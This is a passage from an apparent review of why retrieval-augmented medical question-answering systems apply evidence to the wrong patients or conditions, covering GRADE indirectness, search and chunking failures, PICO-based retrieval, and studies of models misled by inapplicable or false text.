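Guideline panels commonly make this judgement with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. High certainty means the estimated effect is probably close to the true effect, while low certainty means it may be substantially different. As *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* explains, raters start at high and lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in the studies, results that differ between studies, imprecise estimates, signs that unfavourable results went unpublished, and indirectness, which is a mismatch between the study's PICO and the question's.

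A mismatch does not lower the rating automatically. The raters ask how likely it is that the size of the effect would differ substantially because of it. If that is likely, they usually take off one level, and sometimes two. Guyatt and colleagues estimate how often each part of PICO should cost a rating:

- **Population:** seldom, because relative effects are usually similar across groups of patients.
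- **Intervention:** sometimes, depending on the biology and on how far the dose, the drug or the patients' adherence differs.
- **Comparison:** often, when a new drug has been tested against a placebo or a poor alternative although a good treatment exists.
- **Outcome:** very often, when the study measured a stand-in for what patients care about.

When a study measures a stand-in for the outcome of interest, the number of levels the evidence is rated down depends on how strongly the two are linked. For people with end-stage kidney disease, a treatment's effect on calcium and phosphate in the blood is a very indirect guide to whether it prevents fractures, so the evidence is rated down two levels. Its effect on bone density is a better guide, and that evidence may be rated down only one level.

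Errors of population can still do harm despite the low figure for population, which has two limits. First, it concerns relative effects. A drug that cuts deaths by a fifth saves 4 in every 100 patients when 20 of them would otherwise have died, but only 4 in every 1,000 when 20 of those would have died. An answer that quotes the 4-in-100 benefit to a low-risk patient overstates it tenfold, even though the relative effect is the same. Second, the figure mostly reflects differences such as age and other illnesses among people with the same condition. Guyatt and colleagues call it unwise to assume similar benefits for a different condition. Sepsis and blood loss are different conditions, so the figure doesn't justify applying evidence about one to the other.

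Panels also have to explain why a difference would matter. *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines*, a review of ways to help people stop taking sleeping pills and sedatives, treated evidence on non-drug methods as indirect if it came mainly from trials before 2000. The reviewers reasoned that people may now react differently to them. Leaflets sent by post, for example, may work less well in a digital age.

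### When extrapolation is fair

Sometimes indirect evidence is the best available. People on dialysis who need a new heart valve can receive a mechanical one, which requires long-term blood thinners, or one made from animal tissue, which does not. Studies comparing the two directly provided only very low certainty about bleeding. Reviewers therefore used five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin against placebo in other patients, where bleeding was 2.99 times as frequent with warfarin (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13). They lowered their certainty rating because this evidence was indirect, but still had moderate certainty that mechanical valves lead to more bleeding.

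That extrapolation concerned a harm, and harms tend to carry over better than benefits. A drug's side effects are often similar whatever illness it treats, while its benefit depends on the illness. Another team pooled trials of corticosteroids in sepsis, pneumonia and acute respiratory distress syndrome to estimate side effects more precisely. A passage about corticosteroids in sepsis could therefore be fair evidence of side effects in a patient with pneumonia but poor evidence that the drug would help.

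These cases suggest that extrapolation is acceptable in a medical answer if the answer discloses the gap between the source and the patient and gives a reason to think the effect carries over. The warfarin reviewers did both. A panel that found very little evidence on antibiotics for children with pancreatitis partly met this standard. It searched for adult studies, based its recommendation on them, and described the evidence as limited.

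The best reason to extrapolate from one group of patients to another is data from both groups showing that the effect is similar, but then little extrapolation is needed. Otherwise the reason has to come from biology or from comparable conditions, which Guyatt and colleagues call less secure. Their warning example is the early enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin against covid-19. The people who promoted these drugs also had reasons drawn from other conditions. An answer's confidence should therefore match the strength of its reason, and an answer that rests on a plausible mechanism alone should present the treatment as uncertain.

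An answer that extrapolates without saying so is at fault even if the extrapolation is correct, because the reader can't judge it. Human experts do this too. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of guideline recommendations labelled "expert opinion", most of which rested on indirect evidence.

### Rejecting evidence that does apply

A system can also be too strict about which studies apply to a patient. Guyatt and colleagues describe panels that declare there is "no evidence" for a treatment in children when they mean that there are no trials in children. Adult trials may still provide low- or even moderate-certainty evidence, and Guyatt and colleagues think it is better to decide on even very low-certainty evidence than on none. A question-answering system told to reply that the evidence is insufficient, such as Bal and Puhan's, could make the same mistake if it required an exact match between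 study and patient.

Some useful answers have no exactly matching passage. Huang and colleagues give the example of a claim that elderly patients need a lower dose of a drug. Support for it may come from two passages, one linking age to declining liver function and the other linking declining liver function to a lower dose. Neither matches the claim on its own, but together they supply the kind of reason that fair extrapolation needs. However, the researchers' grading scheme rates a passage as high quality only if its scope matches the claim precisely, and it rates a passage about a whole class of drugs as imperfect even where the passage applies. A poor score for scope is therefore a sign that a passage may not fit, but not every poor score is a context error.

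Rejecting a passage also does not show that the claim is false. When Huang and colleagues had six models check claims against retrieved passages, every model's most common inference error was overreach, which they describe as treating evidence that does not contradict a claim as if it refuted it. Another language model graded the reasoning and flagged this error in 6.4% of cases for GPT-5.4, the best of the six, and in 22.1% for Gemma 3.

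Safety filters can add to the problem. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* describes a filter with only two labels, Safe and Unsafe, which assigns Unsafe whenever missing or conflicting information leaves a material safety concern open. This default is cautious, but an honest extrapolation has to leave some uncertainty open, so a filter of this kind could block an answer that states the uncertainty while passing one that omits it.

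## Why does the search return passages about the wrong condition, and how far do better queries and filters help?

When a model applies a passage to the wrong patient, the passage usually came from the search. Ordinary search is likely to return passages about the wrong condition because it ranks them by how closely they resemble the question, and conditions with the same symptoms are described in similar text. It also searches fragments of documents, which may lack the heading that identifies which patients they concern.

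### Why similar text can concern the wrong condition

A doctor choosing between two diagnoses looks for the finding that separates them. In a similarity score, that finding is only one ingredient among many. A simplified calculation for the bleeding patient shows the effect. Suppose each text is a list of features, and its vector has a 1 for every feature it contains and a 0 for every other:

- **Question:** low blood pressure, fast pulse, vascular resistance, heavy drinking, vomiting blood
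- **Passage on septic shock:** low blood pressure, fast pulse, vascular resistance, infection
- **Passage on blood loss:** low blood pressure, fast pulse, vascular resistance, haemorrhage

Each passage shares three features with the question, so both have a cosine similarity of 3 / (√5 × √4) ≈ 0.67. Nothing in the question suggests an infection, but the word "infection" lowers the septic shock passage's score no more than any other unmatched word would.

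A real embedding model would score "vomiting blood" and "haemorrhage" as related. If that match earned half credit, the score for the passage on blood loss would rise to 3.5 / (√5 × √4) ≈ 0.78. But if the passage on septic shock also listed heavy drinking as a risk factor, it would share four of its five features with the question and rank higher, with a score of 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.80. The more incidental detail a vignette contains, the more likely such matches become.

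Sometimes the question doesn't contain the words needed to find the right passage. *R2MED* (2025), a test collection for medical search, consists of questions that are connected to the right document by an answer the question often doesn't state. The printed question about the bleeding man mentions neither cirrhosis nor hypovolaemic shock, yet the most useful textbook passages would use those terms. The searcher therefore needs at least a tentative diagnosis before knowing what to look up.

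Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) found the same difficulty when they tested Google's Gemini models in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*. They turned articles from BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, into 3,200 patient scenarios. When the models had to search the reference work themselves, they had more trouble finding the right guidance for patients with undifferentiated symptoms, which could belong to many conditions.

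Related treatments are also easy to confuse. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, built a system on two German guidelines, one on narrowed carotid arteries and one on acute stroke. Some of its wrong answers came from confusing endarterectomy, in which a surgeon opens a narrowed artery and removes the deposits, with stenting, in which a mesh tube holds the artery open. Both procedures treat the same disease in the same kinds of patients and carry many of the same risks, so passages about them are similar.

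Whether keyword search or embedding search finds the right passage more often seems to depend on the collection and perhaps the language. Vach and colleagues had a language model write a question for each of 384 passages, then counted how often each search method returned the original passage among its top five results. The keyword method BM25 succeeded for 82.0% of the questions and the best embedding model for 78.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on English guidelines, in which the best embedding model scored 96.2% and BM25 scored 80.6%.

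### What a fragment loses

Smaller passages are easier to find but may lack context, according to *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026). One compromise it describes is to search short segments, then give the model the match within a segment twice as long.

Guidelines are especially easy to damage when they are split for search, because much of their content is in tables. Lin and Du (2026), in *From PDF to Evidence*, point out that splitting a document at fixed lengths can separate a dose from the column header that gives it meaning. They instead split 26 guidelines by structure, keeping each table row with its column headers and each paragraph with its section heading, and searched for the answers to 199 questions using both keywords and vectors. The right page appeared among the top five results for 87.9% of the questions, compared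 with 80.4% when the guidelines were split every 500 characters. Splitting by headings alone reached 87.4%, so a system can get nearly all of this gain without parsing tables.

Table parsing helps more with finding the exact spot on the page. When the answer was in a table, Lin and Du's method placed the right element in the top five for 74.7% of questions, against 50.6% when they indexed each element without its context. When the answer was in ordinary text, their method did worse, at 43.6% against 53.5%, because its section units bundled several paragraphs together. They measured only the search, so their results don't show how many wrong answers the extra context would prevent.

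*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) uses a similar approach for European heart guidelines. Each recommendation becomes a separate passage and keeps its class (how strongly the guideline recommends it) and level (how good the evidence is). These labels protect against overstating a recommendation, but they don't specify which patients it applies to. A system still needs the heading or the wording of the recommendation for that.

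Indentation in a guideline can show which patients a line applies to. Lewis and colleagues describe a guideline on thyroid tests that lists two groups: adults with a suspected pituitary disorder, and children and young people. A line under the list, which applies to both groups, calls for a further blood test if a hormone level is low. A language model grading answers applied the line only to children, so it marked down a correct answer about adults.

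In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) searched images of whole pages instead of splitting the text into passages, and used a model that can read images to interpret them. Average accuracy was one percentage point higher than with text passages, but this was a single run, so the gain could be noise. They also examined 100 exam questions that their full system answered correctly and the text version did not. The decisive evidence was a table in 39 cases, text whose layout mattered in 41, and a figure in 20. However, the full system could also search repeatedly and keep notes, so those 100 correct answers can't all be attributed to page images.

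Google's system in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) gives the model about six whole guidelines at a time, so their headings stay in place. It chooses them from a collection of 627 documents by searching titles and specially generated abstracts. These abstracts emphasise features such as the target population and the relevant conditions, so the search takes each document's scope into account. However, Bergamaschi and colleagues found that Gemini models consistently did worse with full reference articles than with condensed excerpts.

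### What experts found in the retrieved passages

The December 2026 version of the study by Kim and colleagues gives the most detailed account of search failures. Eighteen medical experts made 80,482 judgements on 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered every question with and without retrieved passages, producing 800 answers. The MedCPT retriever searched PubMed, textbooks, StatPearls, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia.

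The researchers used expert-written answers to list 1,924 facts that adequate answers must contain, nearly ten per question. Medical students compared each required fact with each of the top 16 passages. A passage counted as relevant if it fully or partly supported at least one required fact. The students also traced the references in the answers back to the passages, and residents and clinical fellows judged whether the answers were factual and complete.

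By this standard, only 21.8% of the passages were relevant, about 3.5 of the 16. For 31% of the questions, no passage was relevant. Together, the 16 passages contained 40.7% of the required facts. Results were worse for exam questions than for patient questions on all three measures, perhaps because long vignettes with an unstated diagnosis are hard to match. For exam questions, 15.5% of passages were relevant, compared with 28.1% for patient questions.

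The models chose relevant passages more often than a random pick would, but they still cited many irrelevant ones and missed many relevant ones. Of the retrieved passages GPT-4o cited, 41.3% were relevant, compared with 43.0% for Llama. Both figures are about twice the share of relevant passages among all those the models received. However, GPT-4o cited only 48.5% of the relevant passages it received, and Llama only 27.4%.

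Statements that cited a relevant passage were more often factual:

| Model | Factual when citing a relevant passage | Factual when citing an irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.0% | 85.3% |

Harder questions may explain part of the difference, because the search finds less for them and the models also know less about them. GPT-4o's small gap suggests that it often stated something it already knew and attached an unsuitable reference. Llama's larger gap could mean that the retrieved passages misled it.

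Retrieval also made whole answers slightly less accurate. The share of answers without factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. When the search found no support for required facts, Llama scored 39.4% for including them, compared with 46.7% for the same facts when it answered without retrieval. It apparently left out facts that it would have stated if it had been given no passages.

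These figures don't count context errors, because "relevant" here means that a passage contains a required fact. A passage about the right disease and patient is irrelevant if it contains none of those facts. A passage on septic shock could count as relevant to a question about a bleeding patient if the expert's explanation contrasts the two conditions, as explanations of exam questions often do. The factuality scores can also miss context errors. An expert could mark the sentence "vascular resistance falls in septic shock" as factual even in an answer about blood loss, because it agrees with established medical knowledge. The study does establish that models routinely receive a large amount of material that doesn't help with the question, which gives them many opportunities for context errors.

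### Better queries and a trained filter

Kim and colleagues then tried two fixes. In query reformulation, the model first answers the question without passages, and the system then uses the model's answer and reasoning as the search query. If the model identifies a burst varix, the query will contain the terms that the vignette lacks.

The other repair is a filter that decides whether a passage contains supporting evidence. The researchers built it by training Llama-3.1-8B on the experts' judgements of 3,200 question–passage pairs. The filter works through the top 256 passages and gives the answering model the highest-ranked ones it accepts. If it accepts none, the model answers without passages.

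They scored the filter with F1, which combines its precision *P* (the share of accepted passages that are relevant) and its recall *R* (the share of relevant passages that it accepts):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The trained filter scored 0.62 out of a possible 1, while GPT-4o without special training scored 0.44. Training on expert examples thus helped more than using a much larger model, but the trained filter still makes many mistakes.

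The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the JAMA cases, averaged over the specialties.

| Model | Closed-book | Ordinary retrieval | Both repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1 | 54.8 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 65.5 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.4 | 80.4 | 84.4 |

Ordinary retrieval helped none of the four models, but better queries and filters improved on its results in every case. With these changes, the smallest model scored 5.0 points higher than it did closed-book. GPT-5.4 scored 5.0 points below its closed-book result with ordinary retrieval and 1.0 point below it with the changes.

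Kim and colleagues found the same pattern across nine models on five sets of exam-style questions. Better models generally gained less over their closed-book answers, and the two best, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, each scored 1.0 point below their closed-book results. They also tested the filter and query reformulation separately on these questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.0% with ordinary retrieval, 57.8% with the filter alone, 58.7% with reformulation alone and 60.5% with both. For the 70B version, the filter alone added only 0.3 points to ordinary retrieval, so most of the gain came from reformulation.

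*A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) has similar findings. In its tests on a textbook collection, reformulating the query and re-ranking the results helped most. The best set-up scored 60.49%, about five percentage points above the model without retrieval.

Strong models probably benefit little because, as Kim and colleagues suggest, they already know most of what the collections contain. The passages then add little and can still mislead. Public exam questions also seldom depend on information newer than the model. Results from Bergamaschi and colleagues support this explanation. Web search raised the Gemini models' adherence to guidance by only 0.8 points on average, but by 4.6 points where the guidance had recently changed. Even then, the models did far better when the researchers gave them the right guideline, so finding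 the right document still limits even recent models when guidance is new.

Reformulating the query also carries a particular risk of context errors, because the search is then based on the model's first guess. In the case mentioned earlier of a child with ehrlichiosis, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, the model first guessed parvovirus, and the search followed that guess. Similarly, a model that guesses septic shock for a bleeding patient could retrieve accurate passages on septic shock, and its answer would look better supported than one given without retrieval.

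Experts checked the retrieved passages for 27 of the JAMA cases. The repairs raised the share of relevant passages among the top eight from 41.7% to 53.7%. But the number of cases without any relevant passage went from five to six, which is no real change in so small a sample. Better queries seem to add relevant evidence mainly when the model is already considering the right condition. After both repairs, 36.3% of the cited passages were still irrelevant.

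### How errors divide between search and reading

If most wrong answers start with the search, improving the search should come before improving the model. Vach and colleagues traced 50 wrong answers from four models that used their German guidelines. They attributed 80% to retrieval, 16% to reasoning and 4% to badly phrased questions. The retrieval failures included passages that were not specific enough, unreadable tables, and information scattered over several places. The reasoning failures included a misread age limit for hemicraniectomy, an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve swelling after a stroke.

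All four models answered the same 85 questions with the same search method, so one bad search could produce up to four wrong answers. The 40 retrieval errors behind the 80% figure could therefore come from as few as 11 questions, since no single model had more than 11 of these errors.

Chen and colleagues divided the errors of their page-image system on MedQA into four groups:

- **Retrieval miss, 35.9%:** no relevant page among the top 100
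- **Filter miss, 19.7%:** the search found a relevant page, but the filter dropped it
- **Misinterpretation, 29.5%:** the system retrieved a relevant page, but the model reasoned wrongly about it
- **Drift, 14.9%:** the model rewrote its query and moved off the topic

All the causes except misinterpretation arise during the search, and together they account for 70.5% of the errors, not far from the German figure. One person assigned the causes in each study, so the similarity shouldn't be given much weight. The line between search errors and misinterpretation is also unclear in Chen and colleagues' system. A relevant page counts as retrieved if it ranks in the top 100, but the model receives only ten page images and twenty short summaries in each round, so some errors classed as misinterpretation may involve a page the model never received.

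Attempts to improve the search can cause filter misses and drift, which together account for about a third of the errors. The attempts can still be worthwhile. Letting the model search up to three times raised average accuracy by 1.5 points, and on MedQA the second round corrected about 7.6% of the errors left by the first. But filters and repeated searches can both remove relevant evidence along with the irrelevant passages.

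Neither study has a category for context errors, which involve both retrieval and generation. When the search returns text on stenting for a question about endarterectomy and the model uses it, Vach and colleagues record a retrieval error, even though a careful reader would have noticed the wrong procedure. Retrieval accounts for a large share of the recorded errors, but the model may still have had a chance to prevent them.

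### Searching by population, intervention and outcome

PICO seems well suited to this problem because doctors devised it to state which patients and treatments a question concerns. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PICOs-RAG*, tested it on 500 questions from Chinese medical forums. Their system predicts the medical specialty, has a language model rewrite the question in professional terms, extracts the PICO elements from the rewritten question, and searches with only those elements.

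In their example, someone asked about a four-year-old with a constantly stuffy nose. The ordinary search returned the case of a 69-year-old man with heart disease. The PICO search returned advice on sinusitis, along with the case of a 15-year-old boy with a mass in his nose. These results are much more relevant, but the boy's case is still a poor guide to a four-year-old's stuffy nose.

Two language models graded the answers, one by whether they covered the best forum reply and the other by whether they were correct overall. With Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model, as the answering model, the full method raised the coverage score from 78.6% to 84.8% and the correctness score from 30.4% to 39.2%. Removing parts of the method gave less encouraging results:

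| Version | Coverage | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, no rewriting | 78.6% | 30.4% |
| Full method | 84.8% | 39.4% |
| PICO without rewriting in professional terms | 64.6% | 22.6% |
| Professional rewriting without PICO | 70.4% | 21.8% |
| Full method without the specialty | 72.8% | 41.0% |
| Full method without the comparison element | 82.6% | 39.2% |

Extracting PICO elements directly from a patient's question gave worse results than leaving the question unchanged, and so did rewriting the question without extracting PICO elements. The two steps helped only when combined, probably because a patient's own words contain too little to extract and a rewritten question has too much detail to work well as a search query. The comparison element made little difference, which is unsurprising because forum questions seldom compare treatments. Naming the specialty improved only one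 of the two scores.

The benefit may not come entirely from the search, because the answering model also received the rewritten question. The graders disagree so widely about the same answers that small differences mean little. The grader for coverage was also the same model that wrote the answers. PICO rewriting is promising for vague questions, but these results are weak evidence that it prevents context errors.

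The same team has also used PICO after the search. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *META-RAG*, have a language model compare each retrieved article with the patient on population (*p*), intervention (*i*) and outcome (*o*). The system adds up the three scores with fixed weights:

*T* = *αT*ₚ + *βT*ᵢ + *γT*ₒ

It then combines *T* with a score for the article's reliability to rank the evidence. This comes closer to testing applicability directly than Kim and colleagues' filter, which looks for supporting evidence. The comparison to the patient also seems to improve accuracy. On 300 MedQA questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 44.0% with the full method and 34.7% without the comparison, a larger drop than from removing any other step.

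The gains over closed-book answers are smaller. On 5,000 MedQA questions, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters gained 0.5, 2.5 and 2.3 points, while a 1.5-billion-parameter version lost 4.3. Each figure uses the number of articles, from one to four, that worked best for that model, which slightly overstates the method's performance.

Another step in the method could cause context errors. It removes articles whose conclusions conflict with the rest, unless they have a high reliability score. If most of the retrieved articles concern septic shock, this step may remove the one about blood loss.

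### Curated guideline collections

Restricting the search to trusted guidelines removes some bad passages before ranking. Lewis and colleagues built such a system from 300 guidelines of the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which they split into 10,195 passages, at headings where possible. With a re-ranker, the right passage came first for 81% of 7,901 test questions and was among the top ten for 99.1%.

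These figures look far better than Kim and colleagues' 21.8%, but the two tests measure different things. Lewis and colleagues had a language model write each question from the passage that the search then had to find, so the question normally names its topic and a single passage answers it. Kim and colleagues used patient and exam questions that each needed about ten facts to answer. Lewis and colleagues observe that the search did poorly mainly when a question was not specific enough, and a doctor with an undiagnosed patient often cannot ask a more specific one.

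Seven clinicians also graded the NICE system's answers to 70 questions. With GPT-4.1, the answers scored 98.7% for accuracy, and each clinician marked an average of one as unsafe. With o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, accuracy was 96.6% and the average number marked unsafe was three. Most of the unsafe answers were incomplete. Some, for example, left out criteria for cancer screening. Leaving out a criterion can extend a recommendation to patients the guideline doesn't cover, even when the search returns the right passage.

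A small, trusted collection helps with questions about its own content. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% of Vach and colleagues' questions correctly without the German guidelines and 57.6% with them. But the confusion between stenting and endarterectomy also came from those guidelines. Curation would exclude text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy but keep a sepsis guideline, because the guideline is accurate and doctors need it.

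Narrowing a collection can also remove useful material. When Kim and colleagues limited their repaired system to textbooks, StatPearls and guidelines, its accuracy on the JAMA cases fell below the closed-book score. Only the full mixture of sources helped on every type of question. Lewis and colleagues tested the NICE system only on questions that its guidelines answer, so they did not test whether it would decline a question that no guideline covers. For such a question, even the closest passage would be about something else.

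## Why do models use a passage that does not fit the patient?

A passage about the wrong condition does no harm if the model ignores it. In the septic shock example, only one of the four Llama versions questioned whether a passage fitted the patient. Researchers have tested several explanations for such failures. Text in the prompt may outweigh what the model learned in training. The model may have learned the relevant facts but fail to apply them. It may settle on a diagnosis early and interpret everything else to match. Or it may tend not to answer that no passage fits, especially if it is instructed to answer from the documents. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same answer.

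Most of the experiments gave the models false text. In a context error the text is true, so a model can't avoid the error by rejecting false statements. The experiments with false text are therefore only indirect evidence about context errors, and their usefulness depends on how similarly models respond to true and false text.

### True but inapplicable text compared with false text

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, made this comparison with 959 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, not medicine. Each question has three short texts. If it asks for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the texts would be:

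- **Applicable:** the correct wage for that date
- **True but inapplicable:** the correct wage a year later
- **False:** the later wage, presented as the wage for the date in the question

The inapplicable text and the false text support the same wrong answer. The models could also choose "insufficient information". The researchers tested six open-weight models (which anyone can download) with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and counted only the questions that each model had answered correctly without any text.

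| Text in the prompt | Share of answers that switched to the wrong one |
|---|---|
| True but inapplicable | 29.3% |
| False | 75.4% |
| True but inapplicable, plus the applicable text | 0.9% |
| False, plus the applicable text | 21.0% |

False text was about two and a half times as misleading as true but inapplicable text, so experiments with false text probably overstate how often a true but inapplicable passage would mislead a model. But every inapplicable text in this test stated the date, place or entity it was about. A medical passage may not say which patients it is about, like the nitric oxide quotation in the septic shock example, which makes it closer to the false text in this test.

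The near-perfect protection that came from adding the applicable text may not carry over to medicine either. When a question is about 2015, the model can use the year to pick the right text, but with a vignette it has to work out the diagnosis before it can tell which passage applies.

In a separate task on 200 of the questions, Wang, Chu and colleagues also asked the models whether the inapplicable text applied. The models identified the mismatch in only 62.4% of cases. Even in those cases, they chose the wrong answer 20.3% of the time when it was the only text they had. Failure to identify the mismatch therefore explains only some of the errors.

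### Text in the prompt against what the model knows

Retrieval would be useless if the prompt could not override a model's memory to some extent. For *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 639 questions from published reports of unusual patients. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 56% correctly from memory and up to 82% with access to retrieved case reports. But models also use retrieved text even when there is good reason to doubt it.

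*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 10,932 questions from five medical collections, including MedQA. A language model wrote 48,889 false sentences, one in support of each wrong option. Eleven model configurations, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, answered each question first without a false sentence and then with one. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The models changed 51.5% of their originally correct answers, in most cases to the option that the false sentence supported.

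The models gave up 69.5% of their correct answers when the sentence looked like a guideline, discharge note or hospital procedure, 65.2% when it was a plain statement, and 18.5% when the claim came from the patient. Retrieved medical passages usually have the formal tone and official source that the guideline-like sentences imitate. The most damaging content was invented exceptions and contraindications, which led the models to give up 64.1% of their correct answers. These are false statements about which patients a rule covers, so the models often accepted a wrong account of who the rule applied to even when they had known the right answer.

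Some of these changed answers may have been reasonable. Clinicians and clinical researchers who reviewed a sample agreed that in 84.3% of cases the original answer was still correct after the addition. The models also did much better when the prompt contained a sentence for every option, including a true one for the correct option. They then changed 18.7% of their correct answers, and average accuracy was 70.5%, almost the same as without any added text.

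Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues tested more extreme falsehoods in *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026). They took 203 questions comparing two treatments, together with the real trials that answer them, and replaced one treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a toxic substance. They left the rest of the text unchanged. Nine models could answer that an outcome was higher, lower or no different, or that they were uncertain.

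When given the trials, the models chose "uncertain" for the altered treatments less often than they did without them, and mostly gave the answer that had been correct for the original drug. Even when the prompt urged scepticism, no model's average rate of "uncertain" answers rose by as much as 13 percentage points. One response questioned the use of cocaine in HIV treatment, but another described a SIM card as a flat and possibly absorbable material.

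The wording of the question makes these results less alarming. The models were asked what "these studies" showed, so a model that accurately reported absurd studies did answer the question. But it still failed to warn the reader, which is a serious fault in a medical answer.

Mo and colleagues also studied how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, represented the word "toaster" in trials where a toaster was the treatment. They trained a simple classifier to tell real treatments from everyday objects using the model's internal representation of each word. The classifier labeled "toaster" an object at first, but consistently labeled it a treatment after about six mentions. This change did not occur when they scattered the word through unrelated sentences from trials. The model seems to have represented the toaster correctly at first and then incorrectly as the text went on, though this is one word in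 one model.

Models may also accept a claim because of who appears to be making it. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026) asked four Claude models yes-or-no questions about 20 medical images, then gave each model a false finding after it had answered. Claude Opus 5, the strongest of the four, abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers when the finding was quoted from a radiologist, but only 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool. The two versions also differed in format and in whether the model had to request the finding, so the radiologist's authority may not be the cause. Retrieved literature resembles both sources, since it carries the authority of experts but often arrives through a tool.

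*CARE-RAG* (Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing true but inapplicable text in medicine. It uses 33 questions on Written Exposure Therapy, a treatment for post-traumatic stress in which patients write about the trauma. Each question appears with the right guideline passages, with the right passages mixed with distracting ones, or with plausible passages from other parts of the guidelines. These last passages are true but don't answer the question.

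Potluri and colleagues report that errors persisted even with the right passages. Thirteen of the 18 models in their results table answered every multiple-choice question correctly, but none answered every yes-or-no question correctly, and scores on those ranged from 0% to 90%. The table doesn't separate the three conditions, so it can't show how much harm the inapplicable passages did. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, many models wrote that a therapist may give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. The guidelines discourage specific feedback, but the therapist can comment on matters such as how long the patient wrote.

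### Facts that models know but do not apply

A model can override a passage with its own knowledge only if it applies that knowledge to the patient. In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) tested whether six models do this. They gave the models short clinical descriptions, without retrieved passages or deliberately false research, and asked whether a statement followed from each description, contradicted it or did neither. They also checked separately whether the models knew the fact needed to decide.

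In one of their examples, a 68-year-old woman with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of metformin, a diabetes drug, twice a day. The statement to be judged is that the drug will improve her blood sugar and protect her heart and kidneys. Metformin helps many people with diabetes, but it is contraindicated at her level of kidney function because it can cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid. The models confirmed this when asked directly, but some of their responses did not account for the danger when the task was to judge the claimed benefits. This is the same kind of mistake as an error of population, except that the inapplicable fact comes from the model's memory rather than from a retrieved passage.

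Accuracy averaged 0.04 out of 1 on tasks that require combining drug, dose and diagnosis, and 0.49 on causal attribution tasks, which require judging whether a result shows that a treatment caused an improvement. Every model except the smallest, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, scored at least 0.95 on the knowledge checks for causal attribution.

These scores probably exaggerate the gap. Each task had only ten examples, and the marking is inconsistent. In a causal example, 40% of wounds had healed two weeks after treatment with an ointment, and the statement to assess was that the ointment speeds healing. There was no comparison group, so the claim is unproven but not refuted. The researchers accept "neutral" as correct in their discussion, but their template for such questions sets the answer as "contradiction", so a model that reasoned well could lose points.

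Newer models show a similar gap on a much larger test. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on 1,536 items that physicians wrote in Chinese. The systems scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on guideline knowledge, but between 0.292 and 0.658 on patient scenarios that stated the clinical question. They scored between 0.182 and 0.447 on real laboratory reports, where they first had to find the problem themselves.

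For the laboratory reports, the average score was 0.770 for picking out the important clinical information and 0.165 for matching it to evidence. To earn the matching points, a response had to state the relevant rule and name a source, so a correct but brief answer could lose them. Longer responses scored higher in the two models that Zhao and colleagues tested for this. The average score for applying evidence was higher, at 0.366, which suggests that the matching score was low partly because of what the models left out of their responses. The researchers supplied no misleading text, so they tested the skill needed to avoid context errors without directly testing for the errors.

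Cancer genetics offers a closer test, because a drug can work against one mutation in a gene and fail against another. For example, imatinib targets the protein made by the ABL1 gene, but tumours with the T315I mutation in that gene don't respond to it. In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) collected 1,464 cases in which a database lists a mutation as causing resistance to a drug, and asked ten models whether the drug was a suitable option for the patient.

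In the main set of 312 resistance cases, models endorsed the drug between 21.8% and 81.4% of the time. The highest rate, from Qwen 2.5 7B, means little by itself because the model also endorsed 82.3% of the drugs in a comparison set where the mutation made the tumour sensitive. Claude Opus 5 did distinguish between the two sets, endorsing 23.7% of the drugs in the resistance cases and 70.1% in the comparison set.

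When Ashrafi and Daneshjou asked about the resistance separately, the seven models they tested this way stated it in 63.5% to 88.5% of cases. Yet GPT-4o endorsed the drug in 60.5% of the cases where it had stated the resistance, compared with 35.4% of those where it had answered that it didn't know. For Claude Opus 5, a newer model, the figures were 9.9% and 58.9%. GPT-4o's recommendations therefore had little connection to what it could state about the resistance, while those of Claude Opus 5 were mostly consistent with it.

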